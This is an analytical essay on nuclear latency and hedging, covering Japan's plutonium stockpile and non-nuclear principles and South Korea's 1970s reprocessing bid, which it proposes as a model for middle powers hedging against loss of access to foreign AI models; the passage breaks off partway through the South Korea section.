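# Nuclear latency and threshold states as a model for sovereign AI hedging

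## What nuclear latency is and why it is compared with AI

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without a nuclear weapon to make the material for one. Japan, which has a large stock of plutonium, is the usual example. A threshold state has enough latency to build a weapon soon after deciding to, and its breakout time is the time between that decision and the finished weapon. Some states acquire latency as a by-product of nuclear power. Others want the option to build a weapon in case their protector, a stronger ally that guarantees their security, fails them. Deliberately keeping an option open as insurance is called hedging.

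Analysts have begun to apply these ideas to artificial intelligence. The most capable AI systems come from a handful of companies, mostly American, and other countries can use them only as long as the companies and their governments allow it. In 2025 the US government sorted countries into tiers for buying AI chips, and in June 2026 it cut off foreign access to two AI models. One proposed response is "AI latency", in which a middle power would keep enough chips, skilled people and good-enough models at home to replace the foreign systems if it lost them. The nuclear precedent is appealing because states have lived for more than half a century with a nuclear order that sorts them into tiers, and many have hedged without leaving it.

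### Why making the material is the hard step

A state that wants a nuclear weapon has to obtain fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), turn it into a weapon, and fit the weapon to a delivery system such as a missile. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, writes in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) that obtaining the material is by far the most difficult step. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the useful isotope, which is scarce in natural uranium. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant also have civilian uses, since most power reactors run on lightly enriched uranium and some can burn recovered plutonium.

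These plants take a long time to master. According to figures Fuhrmann compiled, states needed about six years on average to demonstrate an enrichment or reprocessing technique, and about ten to produce material in significant quantities. Only seven of the eighteen countries that tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges succeeded. Those seven took fifteen years on average to build a large-scale plant; Iran took twenty-one.

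A state that already runs such a plant has already been through most of that wait, so scholars now treat the plant as the test of latency. The CIA reasoned the same way in 1958, when it judged that only France, Canada and Sweden could join the nuclear powers within five years. Unlike other countries with plenty of industry, these three had fissile material or could get it quickly.

The test is good but can mislead. Fuhrmann accepts that a highly industrialised state with no plant might build a weapon in less than a year if it made the bomb its top national priority. General engineering skill therefore matters, even if outsiders rarely worry about a country that has only that.

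Estimates of the time from plant to bomb vary widely. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) reviews the main ones. In 1977 a team led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter estimated one year for nine states with access to fissile material, including Japan and West Germany. The team estimated four years for fifteen states that had a reactor but no way to extract the plutonium, and six or more for all others. In a 2006 model by Robert Harney and colleagues, even a state with a prototype enrichment plant needed about four years. By contrast, the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent expert group that Fuhrmann quotes, wrote of weeks for a state that has separated plutonium.

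Much of this spread probably comes from different assumptions about where the state starts and what counts as finished. Harney's team assumed careful American-style testing and no secret preparation, but a government content with one crude device could skip much of that. Sagan also objects that both the 1977 and the 2006 estimates rely on American experience, and he doubts that any general measure of latency is possible, because states at the same technical level differ in competence and urgency. A breakout time therefore means little unless we know what the state already has and what it is trying to finish, and the same will be true for AI.

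### Capability and intention

Nuclear latency is a state's ability to build a nuclear weapon, and hedging is the strategy of deliberately keeping that ability. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite used hedging to help explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that forecasters expected in the 1960s never appeared, although he gave most of the credit to American pressure and inducements. He defines hedging as a national strategy that lies between pursuing a weapon and rolling back a weapons programme. *Iran's Nuclear Programme*, a case study of hedging, defines it as "nuclear latency with intent". It looks for evidence of that intent in the technical record, the government's account of its programme, and its diplomacy.

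Hedging is hard to detect because a centrifuge that makes reactor fuel looks much like one that makes material for a bomb. John Carlson asks in *“Peaceful” Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency* whether outsiders could agree on criteria for telling the two purposes apart. His candidates include making more material than the country's reactors could use, obstructing inspectors, giving the military a large role in a supposedly civilian programme, and buying on the black market. A flagrant case will meet several of these criteria, but a state that declares everything and has a plausible energy plan may meet none of them and still be hedging.

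*Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) lists Spain, along with Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands, as a latent state that had a nuclear energy programme but never a weapons programme. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann, 2025) reports that in 1973 the Spanish government showed Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, a study indicating that Spain could build a bomb quickly. Fuhrmann interprets this as a request for more protection, backed by a threat. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can use the possibility of a weapon as leverage without starting a programme to build one.

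Sometimes a government has no settled intention. Sagan separates nuclear "ambiguity", where outsiders do not know what a government wants, from "ambivalence", where the government itself is undecided or divided. Intentions also change. Whitlark and Mehta note that Taiwan went back and forth between energy and weapons over its nuclear history.

Outsiders often judge the country more than the equipment. Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, observes in the New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* that many people worry about Iran's enrichment but hardly anyone worries about Germany's share in the European enrichment consortium URENCO. He adds that Germany is not especially close to a weapon, so politics explains only part of the difference.

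Some statistical evidence suggests that hedging is more common than governments admit. Whitlark and Mehta compared states over time and found that alliances, lasting rivalries and economic capacity were associated with acquiring latency, while energy needs generally were not. A pattern across many countries cannot establish any one government's motives, but it does make wanting only electricity a weaker default explanation than it sounds.

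### How many states have had it

Whitlark and Mehta count 32 states that had nuclear latency at some time, including the 10 that obtained nuclear weapons. The other 22 had the means to make the material for a weapon but never built one. Seventeen of them had a weapons programme at some point, and five had only energy programmes.

Other counts are similar. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) found 31 latent states between 1939 and 2012, counting any country with at least one enrichment or reprocessing plant, however small. *Influence Without Arms*, a talk by Fuhrmann (2024) on his book of the same name, used newer data and counted 33 countries and about 250 sites.

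This broad count includes both laboratories that produce grams of fissile material and plants that could supply an arsenal. Fuhrmann's book therefore distinguishes two levels of latency, as Lodgaard explains in a short review. Partial latency is the ability to make gram quantities of fissile material in a laboratory, and full latency is the ability to make enough for at least one bomb. Of the 33 countries, thirteen reached only partial latency, ten reached full latency but did not build weapons, and ten built weapons.

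Much larger counts of capable states also circulate, but most of them measure something else. Sagan traces a count of 34 states in 1982 and another of 48 in 1992 to indicators such as steel production, electricity supply and car manufacturing. On a later index of this type, Trinidad and Tobago scored higher than North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test. Sagan argues that these indices measure self-sufficiency, meaning how independently a state could run a long weapons programme, when the question was how quickly it could produce a weapon. The same confusion can arise in discussions of national AI programmes, because a country may own much of its AI industry and still be slow to replace a model it has lost.

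Even the number of armed states depends on how they are counted. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a study of latency and international cooperation, gives thirteen states "once or currently armed", presumably by including Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons and sent them back to Russia.

Among American allies today, Fuhrmann writes, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands have large enrichment or reprocessing plants, while South Korea has done only laboratory-scale work and Poland has done none. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), he still thought the first three were the best placed to gain influence from their ability to build nuclear weapons.

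### The treaty bargain

All of these allies belong to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It divides its members into two classes. States that had built and tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. They promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and not to help others get the bomb. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, under Articles II and III of the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Safeguards are inspections and accounting, run by the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV recognises every member's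 right to peaceful nuclear technology and encourages better-equipped members to share it.

Latency is lawful under this arrangement. A member may enrich uranium or separate plutonium under inspection, but it breaks the rules if it diverts the material to a weapon or hides its activities. How far the right to peaceful technology covers enrichment has been disputed, and Whitlark and Mehta call the point historically vague. The arrangement may even increase latency. The book chapter *Latency* (2022) finds that membership of the nonproliferation regime adds to members' underlying ability to make a weapon, as one would expect when the regime rewards restraint with civilian technology.

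A threshold state that decided to build a bomb could do it secretly or openly. The Washington Institute describes open breakout as using declared plants to make the material in breach of the treaty, or withdrawing from the treaty first. Withdrawal requires ninety days' notice. North Korea is the only member to have broken out openly.

The states that export nuclear technology have never relied on the treaty alone. As Fuhrmann describes, the United States encouraged the spread of reactors while working hard to keep enrichment and reprocessing plants from spreading too. States are therefore classified in two ways. The treaty sets out which states may have weapons, and exporters decide, case by case, which may buy the sensitive equipment. Only the exporters' classification has a close parallel in AI.

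### The AI side of the comparison

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. To train a model, a developer processes enormous amounts of data on thousands of chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Running the model means using the finished parameters to answer requests. One answer takes little compute, but serving a whole country's ministries, hospitals and firms takes a great deal every day.

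A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its owner usually keeps the parameters on its own machines and sells access over the internet, and can therefore cut off access immediately. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them on their own machines. Nobody can recall those copies, but open-weight models have generally been less capable than frontier models. Sovereign AI is compute, models and skills that a state controls well enough to keep using without foreign permission.

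Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and, well behind it, China. American companies also design most of the leading chips, although factories in Taiwan make them. The United States, and to a lesser degree China, is therefore a supplier state, one that controls the chips or models on which others depend. When a supplier state decides which countries get the best chips and models, and on what terms, it creates a tiered access order.

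AI latency is the capacity to quickly build or deploy a good-enough replacement model if a state loses access to frontier models. It has no single hard step comparable to producing fissile material. Training a model requires many chips and people who know how to use them. A state can skip training by using an open-weight model, but it would then probably lack enough chips to run the model for everyone who needs it. No treaty forbids either option, so an AI hedger that "breaks out" violates no agreement unless it has accepted conditions from its supplier.

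The table pairs parts of the nuclear case with parts of the AI case. The pairings are a hypothesis to test against the histories of the nuclear hedgers and the newer record in AI, and each could fail in an obvious way.

| Nuclear case | AI counterpart | Where the pairing could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Chips | Plutonium keeps for decades, while chips age and the frontier moves on |
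| Protector | Supplier state | A protector promises to defend its ally; a supplier sells the very thing the hedger wants to replace |
| Safeguards | Export conditions | An international agency inspects under a treaty; a supplier government can write export conditions alone and change them |
| Breakout time | Time to a working replacement model | A bomb either exists or does not; "good enough" depends on the task |

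## Japan: decades of plutonium and no bomb

For about thirty years Japan has owned enough separated plutonium for more than a thousand bombs, and there is no sign that it has ever started to build one. It got the plutonium through an energy programme, under inspection and with American permission. Officials privately asked several times whether the country should go further towards a bomb, and some of their answers have since become public.

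### A fuel cycle for a country without fuel

Japan has almost no uranium, oil or gas. In 1955 its parliament, the Diet, passed the Atomic Energy Basic Act, which limited nuclear work to peaceful purposes. The government's first long-term plan, in 1956, aimed for a closed fuel cycle, in which reactors burn plutonium recovered from used fuel. The best reactors for this would be fast breeders, which make more plutonium than they consume. In theory, breeders would have turned imported uranium into something close to a domestic energy source.

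Japan's first commercial power reactor, a British design, started up at Tokai in the mid-1960s. In 1967 the government set up a public corporation to develop breeders and reprocessing. The breeder programme never got past its prototype, Monju, which leaked sodium in 1995 and hardly ran again before the government abandoned it in 2016. Meanwhile, the power companies had contracted British and French plants to reprocess their used fuel, so plutonium kept accumulating with no breeders to burn it. The fallback is to blend the plutonium with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel for ordinary reactors. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), the government's advisory body on nuclear policy, counted only four reactors using MOX in February 2026.

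### The non-nuclear principles and the secret studies

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Eisaku Sato became prime minister a few weeks later and told the American ambassador that if a neighbour had nuclear weapons, it was only common sense to have them too. In January 1965 he made the same point to President Lyndon Johnson, but added that the Japanese public would not accept it. Johnson assured him that Japan could count on the American nuclear deterrent.

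In December 1967 Sato told the Diet that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Early in 1968 he made these Three Non-Nuclear Principles one part of a four-part policy, alongside nuclear disarmament, peaceful nuclear energy and reliance on American deterrence. The promise to go without nuclear weapons therefore depended on American protection from the start. In 1969 Sato privately told the American ambassador that the principles were nonsense. The Diet endorsed them in 1971 but never made them law, so a cabinet can still reword them.

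While Sato was making these statements, an intelligence office under the cabinet was paying four academics to study whether Japan could build a bomb and whether it should. They reported in two parts, in 1968 and 1970, but the study stayed unknown to the public until the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* revealed it in 1994. Yuri Kase analysed the text in *The Costs and Benefits of Japan's Nuclearization* (2001). The four thought that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs fairly easily, but that a credible force with its own missiles would be much harder and more expensive. Japan also had no reprocessing plant yet, and its reactor fuel was under safeguards. They were more negative about the strategic case. Japan's people and industry are concentrated in a few cities, so the country would fare badly in any nuclear exchange with China. They also expected a bomb to isolate Japan diplomatically and divide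 it at home, and they advised against building one.

Yasuhiro Nakasone, who ran the Defence Agency in 1970 and later became prime minister, recalled in his memoirs that he had ordered a private estimate of what it would take to build nuclear weapons. The answer was about five years and 200 billion yen, but a major difficulty was that Japan had nowhere to test them. In 1969 a policy planning group in the Foreign Ministry wrote that Japan should go without nuclear weapons for the time being, but always keep the economic and technical potential to make them and let nobody interfere with that potential. This is hedging in the strict sense, though no cabinet is known to have adopted the planning paper.

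### Okinawa

The United States had governed Okinawa since 1945 and kept nuclear weapons there. Sato wanted the islands back without the weapons. American officials wanted Japan in the new nonproliferation treaty and worried that a resentful Japan might drift away from the alliance and reconsider the bomb. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon agreed to return Okinawa in 1972. Japan signed the treaty less than three months later.

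Scholars of nuclear bargaining, including Tristan Volpe, have examined whether Japan used its latency in the Okinawa talks. Japan's nuclear potential probably made Washington more attentive to Sato, but there is little evidence that it secured the islands' return. Although the timing fits, the Americans had more pressing reasons to settle. Protest on Okinawa threatened the American bases there, and from 1970 either government could end the security treaty with a year's notice. Nixon was also not especially keen on Japan joining the nonproliferation treaty. In January 1972 he suggested to Sato that Japan could take its time over ratifying and keep a potential enemy worried, then asked him to forget the remark.

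In return, Sato signed a secret minute with Nixon that allowed the United States to bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in an emergency. Washington would consult Tokyo first, and Japan would agree without delay. Sato's family revealed his copy in 2009. A Foreign Ministry expert panel later doubted that the minute had bound his successors. The panel also confirmed another understanding, under which Japan let American ships carrying nuclear weapons call at its ports during the Cold War. *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu, 2026) mentions this understanding too. The third principle was therefore never as firm as the public believed.

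### Ratification, Tokai and American consent

Japan took six years to ratify the treaty. Some members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party did not want to give up the option of building a nuclear weapon. The government and the power industry also wanted assurance that inspectors would treat Japan no worse than the members of Euratom, the European nuclear community, which had its own inspection system. Once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepted terms along those lines, the Diet approved the treaty, and Japan ratified it in June 1976.

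A dispute with the United States followed almost at once. Japan had built a French-designed reprocessing plant at Tokai and was about to start it. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a supposedly peaceful programme, and President Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, wanted to stop reprocessing everywhere. He suspended it at home and asked other countries to do the same. Most of the fuel the Tokai plant was due to process was American, and under a 1968 agreement Japan could not reprocess American fuel until both governments were satisfied with the safeguards. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda treated the plant as vital to Japan's energy supply.

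The two governments agreed in September 1977 that Japan could run the plant for two years on up to 99 tonnes of used fuel. Japan put off building a facility to turn the product into pure plutonium oxide, and later adopted a process that mixes plutonium with uranium before either becomes powder. The mixture can still be made into reactor fuel, but anyone who wanted a bomb would first have to separate the plutonium from the uranium.

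The United States was both Japan's protector and its fuel supplier, and it kept rights over the fuel used at the Tokai plant, which it had neither built nor paid for. Japan stayed in the arrangement and pressed for better terms. Conditions on American chips can similarly continue to apply when the chips are in a foreign data centre.

For the next decade, Japan had to keep asking the United States for extensions. An agreement that took effect in July 1988 ended this by giving American consent in advance, for thirty years, to reprocessing and plutonium use at listed facilities. The United States could suspend its consent if the risk of proliferation or the threat to its own security rose sharply. The agreement renewed automatically in 2018 without a fixed term, and either side can now end it with six months' notice.

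### The stock and the plant that does not run

At the end of 2025 Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, more than three-quarters of it in Britain and France, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out a state making one bomb. Japan's total is about 5,550 times that amount.

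| Where the plutonium is | Amount (kg) | Significant quantities (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: reprocessing plants | 3,781 | 470 |
| Japan: fuel fabrication plant | 3,907 | 490 |
| Japan: reactors and research sites | 2,224 | 280 |
| Britain | 21,693 | 2,710 |
| France | 12,788 | 1,600 |
| Total | 44,392 | 5,550 |

No other country without nuclear weapons holds nearly as much plutonium as Japan. In the Cabinet Office's comparison for the end of 2024, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland each held less than about 50 kg, against 8.6 tonnes inside Japan. The amount inside Japan grew by 15 per cent in 2025, to 9.9 tonnes, because a French plant shipped 1.3 tonnes of Japanese plutonium, made into MOX fuel, to the Takahama power station. Japan neither separated nor burned any plutonium that year.

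The figure of 5,550 bombs overstates how ready Japan is. In a crisis, Japan could not get the plutonium held in Europe unless Britain and France chose to ship it. At home, about 7 tonnes is mostly MOX powder and nearly all the rest is in finished fuel, so a bomb-maker would have to extract the plutonium chemically and turn it into metal. The plutonium in Japan is also poorly suited to weapons, because only 67 per cent of it consists of fissile isotopes, compared with over 90 per cent of weapon-grade plutonium. The other isotopes give off heat and stray neutrons, which complicate the design and can make the explosion fizzle. One isotope also decays into americium, which makes old stocks more radioactive and harder to handle.

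These obstacles would slow Japan down but not stop it. The United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, and the IAEA assumes for planning purposes that a prepared state could turn fresh MOX into metal bomb parts within weeks. One per cent of the plutonium in Japan amounts to twelve significant quantities. With that much available, extra tonnes would barely shorten the breakout time, because the remaining work is on the weapon.

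Japan's ability to make more plutonium is weaker than its stock suggests. The Tokai plant is being dismantled. Its successor, at Rokkasho in the northern prefecture of Aomori, has been under construction since 1993 and was due to open in 1997. Jiji Press, in *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), counted 27 postponements. Equipment failures caused most of the early ones. Stricter safety rules and a long review by the Nuclear Regulation Authority followed the 2011 Fukushima accident. A furnace that seals the most radioactive waste in glass held up test runs for about three and a half years. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel, now wants to wait until after the plant is complete to prove that the furnace works.

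The official deadline is the end of March 2027. In the spring of 2026, Aomori's governor said the company would certainly miss it, while the government's spokesman insisted that it stood. The progress report *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026) states that by 8 June the company had finished explaining its detailed design to the regulator and needed another three to four months to prepare an amended application. The next edition shows that it was still preparing the application in late July. In September, the Japan Times' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) said the whole fuel-cycle policy lacked a clear path forward.

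If Rokkasho does open, the stock could start growing again. The company plans to separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027 and 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030, according to *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026). *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023) gives an industry figure of 6.6 tonnes a year at full design capacity. Japan's stated policy since 2018 has been to reduce the stock, but the Japan Atomic Energy Commission expects it to dip to 43.6 tonnes in March 2028 and then rise to as much as 45 tonnes in March 2029, because newly separated plutonium takes about four years to reach a power station as fuel.

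### How long a bomb would take

Published estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon range from days to five years. Joe Biden, then US vice-president, said in 2016 that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight". Journalists and analysts often give six months to a year, which is close to the one year that Wohlstetter's team allowed in 1977. According to an internal government paper that the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* reported on in 2006, a prototype warhead would take at least three to five years, 200 to 300 billion yen and several hundred engineers. Nakasone had also estimated five years, at a time when Japan had hardly any separated plutonium.

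The estimate barely changed in 36 years, while the plutonium stockpile grew from almost nothing to tens of tonnes. Part of the explanation is that the two Japanese studies considered something more advanced than a crude device. Such a device, which a government could set off underground or merely announce, needs plutonium metal, shaped explosives and a reliable trigger. A missile warhead must also be small and rugged, and without a test site its designers would depend on simulation. Japan's solid-fuel space rockets could be the starting point for a missile, but satellite launchers do not include a warhead that survives re-entry. A force that could survive a Chinese first strike would take longer still and would probably include submarines.

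People who estimate six months also usually assume that Japanese engineers have already solved the design problems on paper, or would do so in parallel under a government that spares no expense. There is no public evidence of such design work. If Japan started from nothing, it could plausibly build one crude device in about a year and a deliverable warhead in several years. Biden's "overnight" makes sense only as diplomacy, because he was recounting what he had told China's leader, Xi Jinping, to persuade him to put pressure on North Korea.

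### Why Japan has stopped short

The American guarantee is the best-supported explanation for why Japan has not built a bomb. Sato raised the idea of a Japanese bomb with Johnson and received a promise of protection, which he later wrote into the same policy as the non-nuclear principles. The academics who advised against a weapon assumed that the alliance would last. Takahashi Kosuke writes in *Takaichi, the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, and a Strained US Nuclear Umbrella* (2026) that the immediate question for a Japan less sure of Washington is whether to allow American nuclear-capable forces onto its soil, and that building its own bomb is a much less immediate one. This suggests that the government has not given up on American protection.

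Public opinion clearly matters, and Sato gave it as his reason for holding back. But it only partly explains Japan's restraint, because governments got round it when they let nuclear-armed ships into port. They could do that by saying nothing, whereas a weapons programme would need money, sites and thousands of people, and would be much harder to hide from voters.

Dependence on nuclear suppliers restrains Japan less than it seems to on paper. Japan imports its uranium under agreements that restrict it to peaceful use, and a supplier could demand its material and equipment back if Japan built a weapon. But Japan could survive losing its nuclear fuel. After Fukushima, it ran no reactors for almost two years, from September 2013 to August 2015, and bought more gas and coal instead, at considerable expense. Wider sanctions would be a far greater threat, because Japan imports most of its energy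 and much of its food.

Inspection serves mainly to detect the diversion of nuclear material. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use during 2025, and the Cabinet Office reports that operators at the idle reprocessing plants could not account for 3.2 kg over the year, less than half a significant quantity. At a plant separating 6.6 tonnes a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent would be 66 kg, or about eight significant quantities, so inspectors at Rokkasho will also have to rely on cameras, seals and their own continuous presence. Even perfect accounting cannot stop a government from openly leaving the treaty, though it can prevent that government from getting a secret head start.

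Jacques Hymans adds a domestic explanation in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011). He argues that so many bodies have gained the power to block Japanese nuclear policy over the decades that a sharp turn towards weapons has become very difficult. Rokkasho is an example of the general point, since a governor, a regulator and several power companies can each hold up a project that every cabinet since 1993 has wanted. The argument is weaker for an emergency, because a cabinet that wanted one bomb could use the plutonium Japan already has without waiting for Rokkasho to open, and a frightened Diet could change the law.

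None of these obstacles would be decisive if Japan believed it had to defend itself alone. Together they make a weapon unattractive enough that a reasonably credible security guarantee has been sufficient to keep Japan from building one.

### Hedge or by-product?

The case that Japan hedged by design rests on what officials wrote and said, including the Foreign Ministry paper of 1969. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, argued for keeping nuclear power partly because it would let Japan build a bomb fairly quickly. In 2012 the Diet added "national security" to the purposes listed in the Atomic Energy Basic Act, though the government denied that this had anything to do with weapons.

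The programme itself looks less like a hedge. Japan's fuel-cycle plan is older than China's bomb. A state that wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly would keep its plutonium at home and hold on to its best material. Japan has left most of its plutonium in Europe, and in 2014 it agreed to send the United States 331 kg from a research facility. Much of this was weapon-grade and far better suited to bombs than anything in Japan's power-station fuel. The shipment left in 2016.

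Reprocessing has also survived for reasons unrelated to defence. Aomori prefecture accepted used fuel from all over Japan on the understanding that Rokkasho would reprocess it. If the government dropped the plan, the prefecture could insist on sending the fuel back to power stations whose storage pools are filling up, and some reactors might then have to close. This risk largely explains why Japan keeps paying for a plant that is almost thirty years late.

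Energy policy produced Japan's nuclear latency, and some officials saw its strategic value and were glad to protect it. Japan never had to justify its ability to build a bomb as a hedge, because that ability came with an industry that had its own customers and defenders in parliament. A government that buys AI chips purely as insurance would have to secure funding for them every year.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

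Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, had wanted for years to loosen the third principle, the ban on letting nuclear weapons into Japan. According to Takahashi, Takaichi objected as a cabinet minister in 2022 to the National Security Strategy's pledge to keep the principles unchanged. In December 2025 an official who advises her on security caused an uproar by telling reporters that, in his personal opinion, Japan should have nuclear weapons.

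The following July, Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi said publicly that nuclear weapons were a topic Japan "cannot avoid". Johnson (2026), in *Japan ‘cannot avoid’ nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*, calls this a rare step for a serving minister. Johnson also reports an April *Asahi Shimbun* poll in which 75 per cent of respondents wanted to keep the three principles and 21 per cent wanted to revise them. Because the poll covers all three principles at once, it doesn't show how many of the 21 per cent want a Japanese bomb and how many would only let American weapons in. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Japan defense chief renews calls for debate on reviewing non-nuclear principles* (2026) that Koizumi renewed his call in early November and backed discussion of nuclear-powered submarines. Such submarines would matter for latency because IAEA rules let a state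 take naval reactor fuel out of normal inspection.

The government plans to finish a new National Security Strategy and two related documents by the end of 2026. On 14 October Takaichi told the Diet that Japan still upheld the principles but that there was room to discuss how the documents would word them. Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026) reports that the newspaper *Nikkei* took this to mean she might keep the principles unchanged and revise the text around them. Three weeks later the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that the leading option was to keep all three principles but state that nuclear weapons may enter Japan in an emergency, according to Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026). Nippon.com's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) described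 the same plan on 10 November. The proposal would publicly state something close to what Sato secretly conceded for Okinawa in 1969.

The governing coalition has lost an important veto player, which bears on Hymans's argument. For most of the past quarter-century, the Liberal Democrats governed with Komeito, a party wary of arms exports and of any change to the principles. Komeito left in October 2025. The new partner, the Japan Innovation Party, asked in June 2026 for a "realistic review" of the third principle. Xinhua reported in *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026) that the government is also considering dropping the mention of the principles from its arms export rules, and that a government source told the *Asahi Shimbun* the old wording dated from the Komeito years. However, Xinhua also reported doubts within the ruling party.

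Chinese state media object to all of this. *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording* (Sun, 2026), in the *Global Times*, quotes a Chinese expert who calls the rewording an attempt to dismantle Japan's postwar restrictions. Lu, in an opinion column for Xinhua, describes a weaker third principle as the easiest first step towards a nuclear Japan, and expects American vessels with a new nuclear cruise missile to call regularly at Japanese bases. China has reason to care, since those missiles could reach it. But weapons under American control would not bring Japan closer to its own bomb, and they could weaken the case for building one by making the American guarantee more visible. The proposal reported in November keeps the bans on possessing and producing nuclear weapons.

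## South Korea: nuclear latency as a bargaining tool with an ally

In the 1970s South Korea tried to buy a plant that would have given it plutonium, and the United States made it stop. Unlike Japan's latency, which grew out of an energy programme, this first attempt was part of a weapons programme, and the South Korean government used the attempt to bargain over American protection. South Korea is now negotiating with the United States for permission to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel. Its history helps show how much a hedger can get from a protector by threatening to build a bomb and offering to stop.

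### The threat and the promise

*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) gives the fullest account of this kind of bargaining. An ally that wants something from its protector, such as more troops, must convince the protector both that it will move towards a bomb if refused and that it will stop if it gets what it wants. The protector has good reason to care, because an ally with a bomb could drag it into a local war and would be harder to control. But the protector gains nothing by conceding to an ally that will build the bomb anyway.

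As a country's nuclear capability grows, its threat to build weapons becomes more believable, but its promise not to becomes less so. Few would take the threat seriously from a country that cannot make fissile material. Once the country has its first enrichment or reprocessing plant, the threat is real, and giving up that one plant is still a fairly small sacrifice. A country with a large industry and a stockpile can threaten very effectively, but because it could restart quickly after promising to stop, it would have to dismantle a great deal or open it to inspection to be believed. Nuclear programmes also become harder to reverse as they mature. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, therefore argues that a state's bargaining position is best when it first becomes able to make fissile material, and expects diminishing returns after that.

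A simple calculation shows why leverage peaks at a middle level of latency. Suppose the protector thinks the chance of a bomb is *r* if it refuses the ally's demand and *c* if it concedes. If the bomb would do it harm *H*, the largest loss it should accept by conceding is (*r* − *c*) × *H*, so the ally's leverage depends on how much a concession would lower the chance of a bomb. To take invented numbers, *r* might be 5 per cent and *c* 2 per cent for a beginner, a gap of 3 points. For a state with its first plant, they might be 40 and 10 per cent, a gap of 30. For a state with a mature programme, they might be 60 and 50 per cent, a gap of only 10.

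The calculation also shows two limits. *H* is large for nuclear weapons but may be much smaller for AI, since a supplier state whose ally builds its own model might lose little more than a customer. A protector can also reduce *r* without conceding anything by threatening the ally, and the United States relied heavily on threats with South Korea.

### The French plant

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw a division from South Korea, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, cites the historian Se Young Jang, who identifies this decision as a major reason President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme. Park already thought that Washington had been too cautious in crises with North Korea in 1968 and 1969. The fall of South Vietnam in April 1975 gave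 him another reason to doubt American protection.

Plutonium was the hardest thing to get. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) traces South Korea's search for it. In January 1972 South Korea approached American and Japanese companies about reprocessing technology, but the US government objected. In May it turned to France, whose atomic energy commission was eager to export. It also negotiated with Canada for power reactors and a research reactor similar to the one that supplied the plutonium for India's 1974 test. Canada withdrew the research reactor after that test. On 12 April 1975 South Korea signed a contract with a French company for a small reprocessing plant. It ratified the nonproliferation treaty the same month, largely because Canada had made this a condition for selling the power reactor.

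American estimates of South Korea's progress varied. In November 1974, Kissinger received a secret report that Park had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977, and that South Korea could have one by 1980 if it broke its safeguards. Two months later, an intelligence study estimated that a bomb and missiles to carry it could take up to ten years. US officials calculated that the French plant could separate 20 kg of plutonium a year, or two and a half significant quantities, if it ran without interruption. With that plant, South Korea would have been at about the level of latency that Volpe considers best for bargaining.

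Washington first got Seoul to accept that the United States could veto the reprocessing of fuel from American-supplied reactors. Then, in August 1975, Ambassador Richard Sneider asked South Korea to cancel its planned reprocessing plant. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott* had summarised the American plan for Kissinger. Under that plan, the embassy would warn that the plant put American nuclear assistance at risk, including a pending loan for Kori-2, South Korea's second American-built power reactor. Sneider could also offer support for a regional reprocessing plant shared by several countries.

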